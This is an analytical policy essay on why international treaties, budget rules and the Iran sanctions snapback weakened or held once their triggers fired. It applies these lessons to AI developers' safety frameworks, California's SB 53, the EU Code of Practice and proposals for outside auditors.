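The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It banned either country from defending its whole territory against missiles and allowed each two sites for shooting them down, a number they soon cut to one. The reasoning was that a country with a good defence might dare to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm that defence. Both sides sacrificed little at the time because neither knew how to build a national defence that worked. The Americans finished their one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months.

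The ABM Treaty began to constrain the United States after March 1983, when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ban did not cover the development and testing of new technologies.

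Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the argument for the broad interpretation. The treaty defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and he argued that Article V applied only to those three components. On his reading, systems based on "other physical principles" fell under a separate agreed statement, which required only that the two sides discuss limits on such systems if anyone created them. On the traditional interpretation, the word "currently" showed that the three components were examples, so Article V covered any system for stopping missiles. The agreed statement then served only to prevent either side from deploying new kinds of defence at its permitted site on land.

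Most of the American negotiators rejected the new reading, including Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation. Allied governments in Europe also objected. Within days the secretary of state, George Shultz, said the broad interpretation was justified but promised that the programme would keep to the narrow one. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the record and concluded in March 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading. Congress then withheld money for tests that only the broad reading would permit. When the Senate approved another missile treaty in 1988, it did so on the condition that presidents interpret that treaty as both branches had understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993.

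This is one of the clearest historical cases of attempted reinterpretation, and it failed. Critics could cite the 1972 hearings, which recorded what officials had told the Senate the words meant, and Congress controlled the budget. Outsiders lack both advantages when a developer reinterprets its own safety framework. The administration also had less at stake than the dispute suggests. Most of the space weapons were years from being ready to test, so its restraint made little practical difference.

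By 2001 the United States wanted a limited national defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and the technology was closer to working. That October the Pentagon postponed tests that might have broken the treaty. On 13 December President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, and six months later the treaty lapsed. Construction of interceptor silos in Alaska began within days.

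When Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to states and groups that might use them against the United States. Some of these threats had emerged since the treaty was signed in 1972, and the Soviet Union, the other party, no longer existed, so his explanation was more than a pretext. But the treaty's purpose was to stop either side from building a national missile defence, and the United States left when such a defence began to look feasible. It faced little visible penalty. Russia called the decision a mistake but still signed a new arms treaty with the United States three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. The day after it took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force.

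### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002, promising to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. The Liberal government could take credit for ratifying right away, while the obligation was still five years off. Emissions were already well above the target and stayed there. In 2009 they were about 17 percent higher than in 1990.

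In December 2011, the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. He said Canada could comply by cutting emissions at home or by buying emission credits abroad. He compared the cuts at home to taking every vehicle off the road, or to closing down farming and cutting off the heat to every building in the country. He put the price of the credits at C$14 billion, about C$1,600 per family.

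The first version describes what it would take to make five years of cuts in one year, so it reflects the cost of delay at least as much as the cost of the promise. A government that began in 2003 would have faced a much smaller C. The second is more informative, though it comes from a minister defending the exit, and the price of credits was falling at the time. Even at face value, C$14 billion was about 0.8 percent of one year's national income. Canada could have afforded this but did not think keeping the promise was worth the money.

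Canada also had little to lose by leaving. Kyoto imposed no fines. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it, and could no longer sell credits. Canada had already refused to take on a target for the next period, so the first penalty would never have applied. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the first period ended and long before anyone would have judged its compliance. The credits Canada would have had to buy to comply were much like the escape fee in Rosendorff and Milner's model, which a party doesn't pay when the fee is more than it would lose by leaving.

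Kent also argued that the protocol did not bind the United States or China, the two largest emitters. This is the argument from competitors again, and it was sound. But it can't explain why Canada joined in 2002 and left in 2011. The United States had rejected Kyoto in 2001 and China never had a target, so Canada knew this when it ratified.

The change of government explains more. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who had opposed the protocol from the start, took office in 2006. In a pure case of time inconsistency, the same party with the same goals abandons its own plan. Canada is a mixed case, because the Liberals had also put off the hard measures, but the Conservatives openly dropped the promise. A company that changes its chief executive or owners runs the same risk, even if its first leader forecast the costs accurately and made the promise sincerely.

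### Russia's neighbors and the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. According to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, Russia's neighbor Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in the next two years, and Finland joined in 2012, followed by Poland. The Baltic states entered NATO in 2004, a Russian invasion seemed remote, and the ban required little of them. It required more of Finland and Poland, which each destroyed about a million mines. Finland had stayed out for over a decade because its army relied on mines.

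Russia, which never joined the ban, has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. In 2023 its minefields helped stop a Ukrainian offensive. This made mines look more useful for defending a long border against a larger army, and made giving them up a greater sacrifice. In its explanation, which the United Nations (2025) circulated, Lithuania stressed that Russia had used mines extensively against a country bound by the ban.

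Human Rights Watch (2025) records that the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each exit took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines. The remaining members expressed "regret". The treaty still had 162 members in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

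The timing follows from the convention's rule that a state at war when its withdrawal notice runs out remains bound until the fighting ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when it matters most. As ICDS puts it, the five states left while they could still do so lawfully. Suppose that belonging to the treaty benefits a state at peace by 1 unit a year, and that being bound during a war would harm it by 50 units. If the state could leave on the day a war began, it would have no reason to leave earlier. Because the rule prevents that, it does better to leave as soon as the chance of war in the coming year exceeds 2 percent.

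A ban on withdrawal that takes effect when the contingency arrives can therefore lead states to withdraw earlier. An AI agreement that barred states from leaving once a trigger had fired would have the same problem. Parties that saw the trigger approaching would leave first, much as Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before reaching the levels at which a pause might have been due. A longer notice period helps only if it exceeds the warning that the parties get. Five governments that feared an attack within years had time to leave under a six-month notice period.

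Ukraine had no such choice. It ratified the convention in 2005 and has been at war since long before its neighbors began to leave. According to ICDS, Ukrainian forces had also used anti-personnel mines, though more selectively than Russia's. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention. The notice (United Nations, 2025) refers to the Vienna Convention only in general terms, while the Ukrainian law relies specifically on Article 62, the rule on changed circumstances. Human Rights Watch reports that the government introduced and adopted the law within days and without public consultation.

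Ukraine's foreign ministry, in a statement carried by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, argued that the circumstances of the invasion "could not have been foreseen" when the country joined, and that the ban now restricted its right to defend itself. Ukraine probably did not foresee an invasion on this scale, but the convention deals expressly with members at war, and everyone knew in 2005 that Russia had not joined. Article 62 also requires a radical change in what the state has to do. The war made Ukraine's duty far more burdensome without changing its content, which is not obviously enough.

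The other members rejected the suspension in December 2025. In the final report of their annual meeting, quoted in Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, they affirmed that the convention does not allow a member to suspend its obligations, and they called on Ukraine to stay engaged. Ukraine is therefore still bound in law, but the others have no practical way to make it comply. They could try to bring a case, but ICDS notes that they would first have to show that a member may sue over a breach that did not injure it. Few governments will want to punish a country for the way it resists an invasion. The wartime lock prevented a lawful exit, so Ukraine suspended its obligations on the basis of a legal argument that almost nobody else accepts.

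Norway also borders Russia, along nearly 200 kilometres in the Arctic, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them again. Norway and other states formally objected to Ukraine's suspension.

Norway's decision shows that a border with Russia was not enough to make a state leave, but it does not show that the others could have stayed with as little risk. Norway's border is short and remote, while the Baltic states could lose most of their territory in the first weeks of a war, so their C was higher. Norway also probably had a higher L, because it hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty in 1997 and has built part of its diplomatic reputation on disarmament. A party that has publicly championed a promise has more to lose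 by dropping it, which is some reason to value a developer's vocal advocacy of its own safety rules.

### Whether states comply because treaties ask little

Political scientists have long argued over why states keep most of their treaty commitments. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states tend to comply because governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, officials follow the rules as a matter of routine, and states feel obliged to keep their word. They held that when states fall short, the cause is usually ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore favored reporting, technical help and persuasion over sanctions, which they thought costly and mostly ineffective.

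George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but suspected this was because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deep treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. On this view, high compliance may only show that negotiators avoided the difficult subjects.

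Suppose that 95 of 100 treaties require nothing difficult and five require a great deal. If states comply with the 95 and break the five, the compliance rate is still 95 percent. The low withdrawal rates in Helfer and Schmidt have the same weakness, because states could produce them either by honoring demanding promises or by seldom making any.

The three cases mostly support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. The ABM Treaty restricted the United States little while missile defences did not work, and the United States left when they became promising. Canada left Kyoto shortly before it would have had to pay to comply. Almost all members of the landmine ban are still in it, but it requires little of most of them. The record of Kyoto's other members is only weak evidence against the argument. All 36 countries that took part throughout the first period met their targets, but the collapse of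 Soviet-era industry or the 2008 recession helped many of them, and nine used credits to make up the difference.

Their argument explains the years between 1985 and 2001 less well. The ABM Treaty already restricted American plans during part of that period, and no court or sanction enforced it. Officials, allies and senators still held the government to the narrow reading, largely by arguing about what the text meant. Chayes and Chayes had joined that argument themselves, in a 1986 article that attacked the broad interpretation. Some countries have also complied with the mine ban despite having real military uses for their mines. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

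Each side could cite a Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. After years of complaints, it admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar. Chayes and Chayes could credit persuasion and the Soviet wish to be seen as law-abiding. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could answer that the United States had refused to conclude a new arms treaty until the radar was gone, which is a form of enforcement.

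Schmidt offers a more general test. If treaties only recorded what states were going to do anyway, cooperation should decline before a withdrawal, as interests change, and the withdrawal itself should have no further effect. Schmidt found no decline beforehand and a clear drop among the remaining members afterwards, so states do seem to attach some value to the commitment itself. But an 8 percent drop in later ratifications is a weak deterrent to a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

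The two accounts also lead to different recommendations for AI. When a developer misses a deadline because its tests were poor or a term was vague, as Anthropic did under its first policy, the right response is help and clearer wording. When a developer fears a rival, better reporting won't remove that fear. An if-then commitment is very shallow before its trigger fires, since it requires little beyond testing and publication, but afterwards it may be deeper than any of these treaties. Good compliance before the trigger is therefore poor evidence of compliance after it, and the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom implies that enforcement for the second stage must be in place from the start. The European Union's deficit rules and the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal were both attempts to provide such enforcement.

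## Rules designed to make a fired trigger hold

A promise is harder to escape if the response starts automatically and someone has to act to stop it. Three sets of rules from outside AI contained a written trigger that later fired: the European Union's limit on government deficits, automatic budget cuts in American law, and the clause in the Iran nuclear deal that restored United Nations sanctions. The outcome depended on who declared that the trigger had fired, who could stop the response, and what consequences they would face for stopping it.

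### The EU's 3 percent limit

As EU governments prepared to launch the euro, Germany pressed hardest for penalties on countries that borrowed too much. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and detailed sanctions to an existing treaty rule that limited deficits to 3 percent of GDP. Five years later, Germany and France were both over the limit.

The ECB's *The Reform of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2005) describes the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts it by writing a report when a deficit passes 3 percent. The Council of finance ministers decides whether the deficit is excessive and recommends a correction. If the country does too little, the Council gives it formal notice. If that fails, the Council should as a rule demand a deposit that earns no interest and can turn into a fine. For a deficit of 4 percent, the deposit would have been 0.3 percent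 of GDP, or more than €6 billion for Germany.

The Commission could say the trigger had fired, but each later step needed two-thirds of the governments' weighted votes. Neither country could vote on its own case at those steps, though each could vote on the other's.

According to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, the Commission reported on Germany's deficit in November 2002 and on France's in April 2003. The Council agreed that both deficits were excessive and set deadlines. Once those had passed, the Commission asked the Council to find that neither country had done enough and to give both notice. When the ministers voted on 25 November 2003, the proposals fell short of the required majority. The Council then adopted "conclusions" that put both procedures on hold in return for promises from the two governments. VOA, the American public broadcaster, reported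 that the ministers wanted the excessive deficits gone by 2005.

The Commission sued. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) explains that the rules list every situation in which the Council may suspend a procedure, and this was not one of them. The Council had also changed its earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission and used the wrong voting rule to do it. The Court annulled the conclusions. But it held that a vote without a majority produces no decision that can be annulled, and it accepted that a procedure could stall for this reason. The ministers had broken the law by adopting conclusions that set out the terms of the reprieve. If they had only failed to reach a majority, the Commission could not have challenged them in this way.

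All sides claimed to be satisfied. Barthelemy (2004), in *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision*, reported that the Commission's president thought the ruling confirmed the pact's role, while Germany welcomed its flexibility. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research institute, told VOA that the Council still had the last word on fines. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, reported that the day after the judgment the Commission decided to make no new recommendations on the two countries until the autumn. In December it accepted 2005 as their deadline.

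The governments then changed the pact.

| Rule | 1997 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Downturn that can excuse a deficit above 3 percent | GDP falls by at least 2 percent in a year, or by 0.75 to 2 percent with further evidence | Any fall in annual GDP, or a large loss of output over a long period of very low growth |
| Other excuses | "Other relevant factors", left undefined | A list that includes research, public investment and the unification of Europe, plus anything the country itself considers relevant |
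| Four procedural deadlines, added together | 10 months | 16 months |

The other factors count only if the deficit stays close to 3 percent and the excess is temporary. When reporters asked the commissioner responsible, Joaquín Almunia, what those words meant, he said "close is close and temporary is temporary", according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

This fits the definition of goalpost-moving. According to a 2005 speech published by the BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, there were procedures against six of the twelve euro countries. Many of the governments that loosened the rules therefore expected to benefit. The ECB had recommended leaving the penalty procedure unchanged. Changing the rules could also be defended in good faith, because economists had criticised the pact since its creation and the original exception, for a 2 percent fall in GDP, hardly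 ever applied. The 3 percent figure survived because it was in a protocol to the treaty, which the governments could change only unanimously. They loosened the exceptions and the response, which were easier to change.

In 2011, after the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for fining euro countries. A fine that the Commission recommends now stands unless a weighted majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which should have led to fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed. That year the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said that it had given France leeway "because it is France". By 2025 no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The new rule made it hard for the Council to block a fine, so the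 decision shifted to the Commission, which had to propose it.

### Automatic cuts in the American budget

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set deficit targets that fell to zero by 1991. If forecasts put the deficit too far above the year's target, the president had to cut spending by the difference, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and several other large programmes were exempt.

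At first the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, determined how large the cuts should be. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give this executive task to an official it could remove. A 1987 law gave the job to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, and raised the targets.

| Budget year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
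|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | – | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | – | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | 0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

For 1990 the budget office forecast a deficit of about $116 billion, so the president ordered cuts of $16 billion, which Congress scaled back within months. The actual deficit was nearly twice the forecast. A recession and the rescue of failed savings banks explain much of the gap, but the law also encouraged optimistic forecasts, because the cuts depended only on the forecast. Congress also learned to meet a target on paper by moving a military payday into a different budget year.

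By the autumn of 1990, meeting the 1991 deficit target would have required cuts of more than $80 billion as a recession was starting. Congress and the president replaced the targets with caps on annual spending and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits had to be paid for. The 1987 change had simply made the targets easier to meet. The 1990 change is easier to defend, because a legislature controls its spending decisions much better than it controls the deficit, and the new rules worked better for most of the decade.

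The Budget Control Act of August 2011 used a trigger that no forecast could affect. A bipartisan committee was to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact them by January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later. The cuts were meant to be unpleasant enough that both parties would prefer a deal, but the committee failed to reach one. Congress postponed the start by two months, and on 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered cuts of $85 billion for the rest of that budget year.

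In 1987, 1990 and 2013, only a new law could stop the cuts. The parties were able to agree on a replacement in the first two cases but not in 2013. Many members of both parties disliked the 2013 cuts, but Republicans wanted to replace them with other spending cuts, while Democrats wanted tax increases to cover part of the gap. Neither side could repeal the cuts alone, so they went ahead.

The automatic cuts did not last in full. In April 2013, after about a week of flight delays, Congress let the aviation agency move money between accounts to end air traffic controllers' unpaid leave. In December it restored $63 billion of spending over two years and paid for this with other savings, including two more years of automatic cuts to Medicare and other benefit programmes. The December deal worked much like an escape clause that Congress could use only by giving up something else. Later deals raised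 the caps for every remaining year through 2021.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran broke those limits. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore included a mechanism, which diplomats call snapback, to restore the old sanctions by default. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

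The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that it was no longer a participant and ignored its declaration. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, whose membership was not in doubt, gave notice. Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, the year after the American withdrawal. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, but by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

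The three governments offered to postpone snapback if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and returned to talks with the United States. Iran's answer did not satisfy them. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension got the same four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

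Russia and China dispute that the UN sanctions on Iran returned. They argue that the three European governments had broken the nuclear deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, which made their notice void. On this account, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the old sanctions ended with it. The EU restored its own sanctions within a day of the UN's return, but China, which buys most of Iran's oil, does not recognise the UN's. The clause worked as its drafters intended in the Security Council, where Russia and China could not block it, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions.

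The expiry date also affected the timing. The three governments would have lost the power to restore sanctions on 18 October, and Russia was due to chair the Council that month. If they had waited to see whether diplomacy worked, they could have lost the option. An AI rule whose trigger is valid only until a certain date would put the same pressure on whoever has the power to declare that it has fired.

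### How the five arrangements compare

| Rule | Who declared the firing | What it took to stop the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficit procedure, 2003 | The Commission, with the Council's agreement | Just over a third of the weighted votes withheld at any step | No notice or fine, then looser rules |
| EU fines since 2011 | The Council finds a breach and the Commission proposes the fine | A weighted majority against the proposal | Fines of zero in 2016 |
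| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings | Budget officials, from forecasts | A new law | Small cuts, then higher targets, then a different rule |
| Budget Control Act | Nobody had to, because the trigger was a missed deadline | A new law | Cuts took effect in 2013 and Congress eased them from 2014 |
| Iran snapback | Any state in the deal | Nine votes in the Security Council and no veto | Sanctions returned, but some states ignore them |

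The responses that took effect nearly in full, in 2013 and 2025, both started by default, and anyone who wanted to stop them needed the agreement of people with different interests. The EU's experience since 2011 shows that a default is not enough if a reluctant body has to start it. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings shows that a legal barrier is weak when everyone who must agree to remove it would benefit from its removal. A developer's safety framework is very weak by that standard, because the same leadership usually judges whether the trigger has fired, decides what response is sufficient and can amend the text.

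Three cases, two of them about budgets, cannot establish a general law. France and Germany were also more powerful within the EU than Iran was in the Security Council, and this may explain the different outcomes as much as the voting rules do. But the two American cases involve the same government and the same kind of cut, so power explains less of the difference between them.

### What California and the EU let a developer change

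California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework for their most capable models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

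The law neither sets the thresholds nor forbids a developer to weaken them. After materially modifying its framework, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore raise a threshold on 1 June and, on 2 June, release a model that would have crossed the old one. It would have to publish summaries of the model's risk assessments by the time of the release, but could wait until the end of the month to publish the new framework and the reasons for the change. Because the law requires a developer to publish the framework it follows, a court might hold the developer to the old version until the new one is published, but the text does not settle this.

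The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to include a changelog with every update to their safety framework, explaining how and why the framework changed. Developers must also give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, within five business days of confirming the update.

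The Code does not expressly prohibit weakening either, but several of its terms limit how much a developer can weaken its framework. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art". The developer must justify why its risk tiers, the Code's equivalent of capability thresholds, keep the risk acceptable, and must add a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must not develop, sell or use the model until it has fixed the problem.

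Two other requirements address weaknesses in the voluntary frameworks. A developer must have tiers for certain risks on a fixed list, including cyber offence, so it could not drop cyberattacks from its EU framework as Anthropic did from its own policy in version 3.0. The framework must also always include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so it can't run out of triggers as OpenAI's did for cybersecurity once Astra reached the top level.

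The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. These estimates would help show whether a developer amended a trigger because it was about to fire, which is the hardest part of identifying goalpost-moving. The AI Office receives the estimates, but the public may not.

The minimum set by "state-of-the-art" can still drop. If the leading developers all loosen a threshold in the same year, the looser version may become the standard practice that the AI Office judges them against.

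### What breaking a framework costs

In California, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the law gives the state no power to stop a release. For the smallest company that counts as large under the law, one penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The law does not say how to count violations, so a long breach might cost several times as much. That would still add little to L, the loss from reneging, compared with what a delayed launch costs a leading developer.

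The law also penalises only some ways of avoiding a promise. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but it can lawfully amend the framework if it gives a justification. A developer that wants to avoid a required response will choose to amend, and one that writes a vague framework has fewer clear commitments to break. The law does restrain quiet reinterpretation a little, because it protects safety staff who report violations and bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

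It also matters which document the law covers. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law. That document's top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, but with a different response. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added safeguards. Only the Preparedness Framework explicitly requires OpenAI to halt development.

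If OpenAI ignored that duty, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy, not the one the law requires. The Attorney General could reply that the law's definition of a framework is broad enough to cover both, and that OpenAI itself says the two together set out its practices. Until a court decides, the strongest promise in OpenAI's documents may have less legal protection than the others.

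The EU's maximum penalty is much larger. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts it at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. But the fine is for breaching the AI Act, and the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. A developer's breach of its own framework is evidence that it has not controlled its risks, but the Commission would still have to show that the developer broke the law.

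The AI Office can also test a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If a developer offers commitments while the Office is investigating a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, so the developer could no longer rewrite them on its own. This comes closest in current AI law to making a promise hold after its trigger fires, but it depends on the Commission opening a case and the developer making an offer. Christoph warns that the unit responsible is small, and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030.

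### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Under both sets of rules, the developer is the first to judge whether a trigger has fired. OpenAI writes that whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is a sensible way to interpret ambiguous tests, but it makes the judgement almost impossible for outsiders to dispute.

Anterola and colleagues propose thresholds that others could check, with a common minimum for all companies and a shared method of measurement. For misuse, they measure expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. Suppose a model would make 1,000 additional attacks possible each year, 2 percent would succeed, and each success would cost $50 million. The expected harm would be $1 billion a year. If the developer's analyst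 thinks only 1 percent would succeed, the estimate falls to $500 million. A trigger set at $800 million would fire on the first estimate but not on the second.

This weakness undermined Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, where the people who made the forecast also wanted a particular answer. Expected harm is still a better unit than an undefined "significant" uplift, because critics can see which number to challenge. But using it makes the choice of forecaster more important. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber figures are illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

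Recent American proposals differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's terms on overriding state laws.

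Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the bills before Congress in early December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these proposals is law.

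The biology tests of 2025 could neither establish nor rule out a dangerous ability. With evidence like that, the government would probably lose in court under Anthropic's draft, and the model would stay on the market. Under an approval rule, the same evidence could keep the model off the market until the developer made a better case. Whether a model is allowed or barred by default may therefore matter more than how the threshold is worded.

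Amodei's proposals from November 2026 include outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This wait resembles the Budget Control Act's deadline because nobody has to prove danger for it to take effect, although somebody must still decide which models are much stronger.

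The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, relies on auditors. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. A voluntary commitment gives an auditor no legal power to declare that a trigger has fired or delay a release, so the auditors' influence will depend on what they may publish and whom they may tell.

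Whether a fired trigger holds will also depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told reporters that without licensing, such evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this concern. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks reported far more honestly, and their factories polluted less. Regulators could assign AI auditors in the same way, although far fewer people are qualified to test an advanced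 model than to measure factory emissions.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu thinks both sets of rules require the wrong document. A justification gives the reasons a framework changed, and a changelog can describe the changes in very general terms, but neither has to identify each commitment the developer altered. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it. A full redline would satisfy this requirement.

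Some evidence suggests that the present duties are too weak. The share of changes that developers left unannounced rose slightly after the California law took effect, although Zhu had only eight revisions to compare. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a detailed changelog covering four versions, but nobody outside the company can check it because the company has withdrawn the first three texts. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same address or version label. A listing duty would need to require developers to keep old versions available.

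This reform would be easy to implement. Any word processor can produce a redline, and the AI Office already receives every update from the Code's signatories, so it could check the lists itself. The reform would also help auditors, who otherwise measure a company against a text it may have just weakened.

A complete list would raise the expected penalty for a quiet change. In the earlier model, a patient developer kept its promise if outsiders were certain to notice a breach, but not if they had only an even chance of noticing. A rule that made detection certain would therefore change that developer's decision. This assumes that somebody reads the list and reacts to it, and the survey experiments suggest that people who never cared about the promise won't.

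Zhu also acknowledges that a redline marks every edit without showing which ones matter. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline gave no direction for two of the five material changes. Developers could also hide a weakened trigger among hundreds of small edits, and they would have to decide themselves which changes are material. Regulators could partly address this by requiring a separate list for triggers and responses, the two parts of a framework most relevant to reneging.

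No list would stop a developer from weakening a commitment if it is willing to defend the change. Congress raised the deficit targets in public, and Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment. A stronger rule would let developers tighten safeguards immediately but apply a weaker trigger only to models whose training began after they published it. A developer could then correct a mistake for future models but could not weaken the trigger for a model it was already testing. Neither California nor the EU has such a rule.

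### When the automatic response is the wrong one

Rules that are hard to suspend can force people to do harm. In *The 2005 Reform of the Stability and Growth Pact*, Kostoris Padoa Schioppa argues that a fixed deficit limit is too tight when demand collapses and too loose when the problem lies in supply. A government that cuts spending when demand collapses makes the recession worse. After distinguishing the two kinds of shock, she concludes that in November 2003 the Commission and the Council should have agreed to stop the deficit procedure against Germany and continue the one against France. If she is right, the Council's lenience towards Germany was good policy adopted for the wrong reason, and a stricter rule would have done damage.

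The American cuts of 2013 are another example. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in February that they would reduce economic growth that year by about 0.6 percentage points and leave 750,000 fewer jobs by the end of it. Officials had to cut good and bad programmes by the same percentage, because the cuts had been designed as a threat and nobody had tried to make them sensible. Snapback did not restore Iran's compliance. Within two months, Iran had ended a new inspection agreement it had reached with the International Atomic Energy Agency in September.

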